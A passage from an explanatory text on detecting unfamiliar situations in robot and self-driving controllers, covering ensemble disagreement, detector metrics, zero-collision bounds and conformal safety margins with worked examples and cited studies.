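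The percentile fixes the false alarm rate but not the rate of missed dangers. Suppose the threshold is 0.15, and disagreement is about 0.5 when a speeding car approaches but only 0.05 when the brakes are worn. The controller then reacts to every speeding car but never to worn brakes, and its false alarm rate is still 1%. To measure the rate of missed dangers, the designer needs examples of dangers, which the familiar episodes don't contain.

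Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020), in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, instead chose their threshold to limit missed dangers. They let a simulated car drive in unfamiliar places, collected 50 scenes that led to a crash and recorded the ensemble's uncertainty four seconds before each crash. They used a similar analysis on a validation set to choose a threshold that missed only a predetermined share of dangers. This fixes the miss rate for crashes like the recorded ones, but the designer can't also control the false alarm rate.

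Another choice is whether to count false alarms by decision or by episode. Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, count them by episode. Their detector keeps a running total of how far its score A exceeds the familiar average Ā:

$$S_t = \max(0,\ S_{t-1} + A_t - \bar A).$$

They record the highest total in each held-out familiar episode and choose a threshold that 1% of those episodes exceed. The total can reveal a small but lasting change. If every score is 0.2 above average, the total reaches 4 after 20 steps, although no single score stands out. The drawback is that the alarm comes later. An episode-level threshold also needs a lot of data, because the top 1% of 100 held-out episodes is a single episode.

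### Measures of a detector

The most direct measure is the detection rate at a fixed false alarm rate, such as the share of dangerous situations that the controller flags when its threshold is set to flag 1% of familiar ones. Some researchers instead report the false alarm rate at the threshold that gives a 95% detection rate.

Both depend on the chosen rate, so many papers report the area under the detection curve instead. The curve plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate as the threshold varies. The area under it is the probability that a random unfamiliar situation scores higher than a random familiar one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. But detectors with the same area can differ greatly at the low false alarm rates a robot needs:

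| Detector | Area | Detection rate at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Always recognises 40% of dangers and guesses on the rest | 0.70 | 41% |
| Scores every kind of danger slightly higher (0.74 standard deviations, with normally distributed scores) | 0.70 | 6% |

The usual measure for predicted probabilities is the expected calibration error. The tester groups predictions of similar size, compares the average prediction in each group with how often the event happened, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. Suppose a collision predictor outputs about 0.01 for 900 actions and about 0.2 for another 100. If 27 of the first group and 30 of the second end in a collision, the gaps are 0.02 and 0.1, and the expected calibration error is 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.028.

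A predictor that always outputs the overall collision rate has no calibration error, so *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado et al., 2019) also uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. If 3% of actions end in a collision, always predicting 0.03 gives a Brier score of 0.029. A predictor that correctly assigns a risk of 0.3 to a tenth of the actions and 0 to the rest scores 0.021, which is better. However, errors about rare events barely change the Brier score. Predicting 0 when the true risk is one in a thousand raises it by only 0.000001.

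Warning time is the time between the alarm and the collision that would happen without it. A car at 15 metres per second that brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs 22.5 metres to stop, so it needs at least 1.5 seconds of warning. A later alarm can make the crash less severe but can't prevent it. Benchmarks often measure the delay between a change and the first alarm instead. A short delay means little without the false alarm rate, because a detector that always sounds has no delay. Nasvytis and colleagues tested two statistical detectors on a simulated robot arm, and both usually raised the alarm very early in the episode, whether or not anything had changed yet.

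The last comparison is between collisions and completed tasks. At roundabouts, one driving method that Filos and colleagues tested had slightly fewer accidents and traffic violations per kilometre than their ensemble, but it reached its destination without a violation in only 8% of runs, compared with 42% for the ensemble.

### Why detection may not prevent collisions

An alarm prevents a crash only if it comes early enough and the fallback action works, and false alarms can cause other crashes. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 trips would end in a crash without a detector. The detector flags 9 of the 10, the alarm comes early enough in 6 of those, and the fallback action works in 5, so 5 crashes remain. If the detector also makes the car brake hard on 200 of the safe trips, and one in a hundred of those stops causes a rear-end collision, that adds 2 crashes. A detector with a 90% detection rate then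 reduces the number of crashes only from 10 to 7.

Detection also helps little when the controller would have coped anyway, as may have happened with the dropped observations in Lütjens and colleagues' test. General caution prevents collisions too, so a fair test compares the detector with a controller that is equally cautious, either at random moments or all the time, like the quadrotor with the constant penalty.

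### What zero collisions establishes

A controller that has never crashed in testing may still have a substantial collision rate. If the true rate is p and the episodes are independent, the chance of no collisions in n episodes is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance is 5%:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After 100 collision-free episodes, the upper bound on the collision rate is about 3%, and after 1,000 it is about 0.3%. To show with the same confidence that a controller collides in fewer than one episode in a million, a tester would need three million episodes without a collision.

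The car at the intersection had no collisions in 100 episodes once it used its threshold. Even if those episodes had not been used to choose the threshold, the car's collision rate could have been as high as 3%. Hoel and colleagues did use them to choose it, which weakens the evidence further, because a threshold can work better on the episodes used to choose it than on new ones.

The bound also applies only to situations like those sampled, so these episodes give no bound for faster traffic. In faster traffic, the threshold prevented most collisions but not all.

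Episodes often aren't independent either. A thousand decisions in one trip don't count as a thousand independent trials, and testing five agents on the same 1,000 episodes covers at most 1,000 different situations. Results from a single trained policy are also weak evidence of how the next training run will turn out.

### Tests on pictures and in simulated driving

An influential early comparison used pictures. Ovadia and colleagues trained classifiers on small photographs and then blurred, darkened or otherwise distorted the test pictures in 16 ways, each at five strengths. One of the methods they tested, temperature scaling, divides a trained network's scores by a single number fitted on held-out familiar pictures. These were the calibration errors across the distorted pictures:

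| Method | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.057 | 0.127 | 0.288 |
| Single network with temperature scaling | 0.022 | 0.049 | 0.180 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.021 | 0.034 | 0.174 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.031 | 0.037 | 0.110 |

Temperature scaling gave good calibration on familiar data and under mild distortions, but not under strong ones. The ensemble was the most reliable method under distortion, and five members gave most of the benefit. Every method became less reliable as the distortions grew, including the ensemble, whose upper quartile was more than three times its lower one. The test measured the ensemble's combined probabilities, so it is only indirect evidence about disagreement between members.

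*Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro, 2021) tested how well three uncertainty methods detected changes to the physics of simple control tasks or corruption of the images the agent received. Ensembles detected these changes best.

Filos and colleagues tested whether an ensemble could also improve driving. Their networks learned by imitating an expert driver rather than from rewards. Each network estimates how likely the expert would be to drive a given path, and the variance of the logarithms of these estimates measures disagreement. The training town had no hills, roundabouts or unusual turns. These were the shares of test runs that reached the destination without a violation:

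| Planner | Unusual turns | Hills | Roundabouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 74% | 70% | 20% |
| Ensemble, best path by the average estimate | 84% | 98% | 38% |
| Ensemble, best path by the lowest estimate | 87% | 88% | 42% |

Planning by the lowest estimate is more cautious than planning by the average, but it did no better overall. Much of the improvement may therefore come from combining several networks rather than from being cautious when they disagree.

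The ensemble's variance four seconds before a crash was a useful warning, while a single network's own estimate was not. More than half of the roundabout runs still failed, because the networks had never learned to drive around a roundabout and detecting their disagreement doesn't produce a good path. When Filos and colleagues let the car request expert demonstrations whenever the variance exceeded the threshold, and learn from them, its success rate rose with the number of demonstrations.

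### Detectors that watch what happens next

Many detectors for reinforcement learning compare a prediction with the outcome instead of measuring disagreement. The probabilistic ensemble dynamics model, or PEDM, draws possible next states from several dynamics models and scores a step by the distance between the real next state and the nearest draw. An error that all the models share can therefore raise the score.

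Nasvytis and colleagues looked for changes that this method would miss. A smudge on a camera lens causes similar errors in every image, whereas most benchmarks add fresh random noise at each step. They trained agents with independent noise and, partway through each test episode, made the noise correlated over time without making it stronger. If errors of +1 and −1 centimetre are equally likely, neither is unusual at any one step. If the errors are independent, the chance that ten in a row have the same sign is only 1 in 512, but a detector that scores one step at a time can't detect the pattern.

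They compared PEDM with DEXTER, their own detector, which calculates hundreds of statistics over the last ten steps. On a simulated cart balancing a pole, the areas under the detection curve included these:

| Change | PEDM | DEXTER |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise of medium strength becomes correlated from step to step | 0.60 | 0.89 |
| Weak outside force | 0.59 | 0.72 |
| Strong outside force | 1.00 | 0.56 |

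Across all the tests with correlated sensor noise, PEDM averaged 0.59, only slightly better than guessing. But it detected the strong force after 1.1 steps on average, while the version of DEXTER with the running total didn't detect it before the episode ended. Nasvytis and colleagues suggest using both detectors.

A simple method can detect correlated noise. *DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) uses only two statistics for each sensor reading: its recent average and how closely its latest value resembles the previous ones. This detector had a larger area than PEDM in 23 of 24 tests with correlated noise, and it trained in about two seconds instead of four minutes. But PEDM was again much better at detecting severe changes to a simulated robot arm, with areas of at least 0.95 for four of the five changes, compared with 0.65 to 0.72 for the two statistics.

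Benchmarks can also overstate how well a detector works. Scores often drift upwards during an episode even when nothing is wrong, and a test that compares scores before and after a fault counts this drift as detection. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) therefore compares each score after the fault with the score at the same time step in a matching fault-free episode. With this correction, delayed observations and changes in motion that happen only with certain actions were hard to detect.

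*Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) reports a larger test of 15 detectors in six simulated environments, with ten separately trained policies in each. Without the correction, eight of the 15 detectors appeared to find faults in episodes that had none. In the earlier benchmark, the correction had reduced one detector's area from 0.90 to 0.54.

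With the correction, the average areas included these:

| What the detector measures | Average area |
|---|---|
| Distance of the state from the average training state | 0.827 |
| Disagreement among dynamics models | 0.864 |
| Prediction error of one dynamics model | 0.911 |
| Prediction error of an ensemble (PEDM) | 0.917 |
| Likelihood of each step under a forward and a backward model, averaged over 20 steps | 0.958 |

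Checking one model's prediction against the outcome worked better than measuring disagreement among several models, and using an ensemble for the check added little. Disagreement depends only on the state and the chosen action, so it can't directly show that a stuck motor has not carried out the command. However, the controller can calculate disagreement before it acts, whereas it can calculate the prediction error only one step later, when it is too late to refuse the action.

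At a medium strength of fault, averaging over 20 steps instead of one added 0.04 to the best detector's area, about as much as its lead over PEDM. Disagreement might have improved with the same averaging. The backward model brought no clear benefit, and Mittag and colleagues recommend leaving it out. The averaged results cover only the four kinds of fault that they could produce reliably in every environment, which excludes delayed observations.

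Even this detector would be hard to use for braking. At the threshold that detects 95% of the steps after a fault, it also flags 12.8% of fault-free steps. A robot that makes four decisions a second would have a false alarm every two seconds on average.

### Margins from held-out errors

Conformal prediction replaces a hand-picked safety margin with one calculated from errors on held-out data. Suppose a robot forecasts where a pedestrian will be in one second, and its largest error on nine held-out walks is 25 centimetres. The designer sets the margin at that distance. If the next walk is drawn in the same way as the other nine, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the ten. It therefore has a one in ten chance of being the largest, so the margin is wide enough with 90% probability.

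In general, with n held-out errors and an accepted failure rate α, the margin is the error with rank

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil ,$$

counting from the smallest and rounding up. With 99 errors and α = 0.1, this is the 90th smallest. With nine errors and α = 0.05, k would be 10, so nine walks are too few for a 95% guarantee.

The guarantee doesn't require an accurate network or normally distributed errors, since a poor forecaster gets a wide margin. The same argument applies to alarms. If a designer records the highest disagreement in each of 99 familiar episodes and sets the threshold at the largest of these values, a new familiar episode has at most a 1% chance of a false alarm. Aljaafari and colleagues describe using conformal prediction in this way in *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (2025), with an ensemble that learns which next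 states are likely. They warn that the method is sensitive to errors in the learned models. The ranking argument also can't limit how many unfamiliar steps go unnoticed, because the calibration data contain none.

The guarantee also holds only on average across situations. If nine in ten walks are along corridors and one is around a blind corner, a margin that works on every corridor walk meets the 90% target even if it fails at every blind corner.

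Above all, the new situation must resemble the calibration data. If a robot's held-out errors in stopping distance are all below 5 centimetres at speeds up to 3 metres per second, the margin will be at most 5 centimetres. That margin would be far too small at 6 metres per second in the earlier braking example, where the networks' average prediction was 3 metres too short.

A robot can break this assumption through its own actions. Mittag and colleagues point out that each action affects later states, so a policy helps create its own future inputs. Suppose the designer collects forecasting errors while the robot drives along a corridor, then adds the margin. The robot may no longer fit past people there, so it detours through a lobby, where people turn more often and the forecasts are worse. The designer could collect new errors in the lobby, but a new margin could change the route again.

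Choosing between plans also makes the margin less reliable. Suppose a planner compares 20 paths, and the margin for each has a 5% chance of being too small. If these chances are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one path looks safer than it is, and the planner is more likely to choose that path because it looks safe. To keep the guarantee, the designer has to calibrate the margin on the largest error among all the candidates, or on the errors for the paths the planner actually chooses.

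Adaptive versions drop the assumption and adjust the margin during use. For example, a robot could widen its margin by 19 centimetres whenever an error exceeds it and narrow it by 1 centimetre otherwise. As long as the margin stays within a fixed range, it must narrow about 19 times for every time it widens, so the long-run failure rate is about 5% even if people's behaviour changes. But the margin widens only after a failure, as do the regions that the crowd planner sizes from recent forecasting errors.
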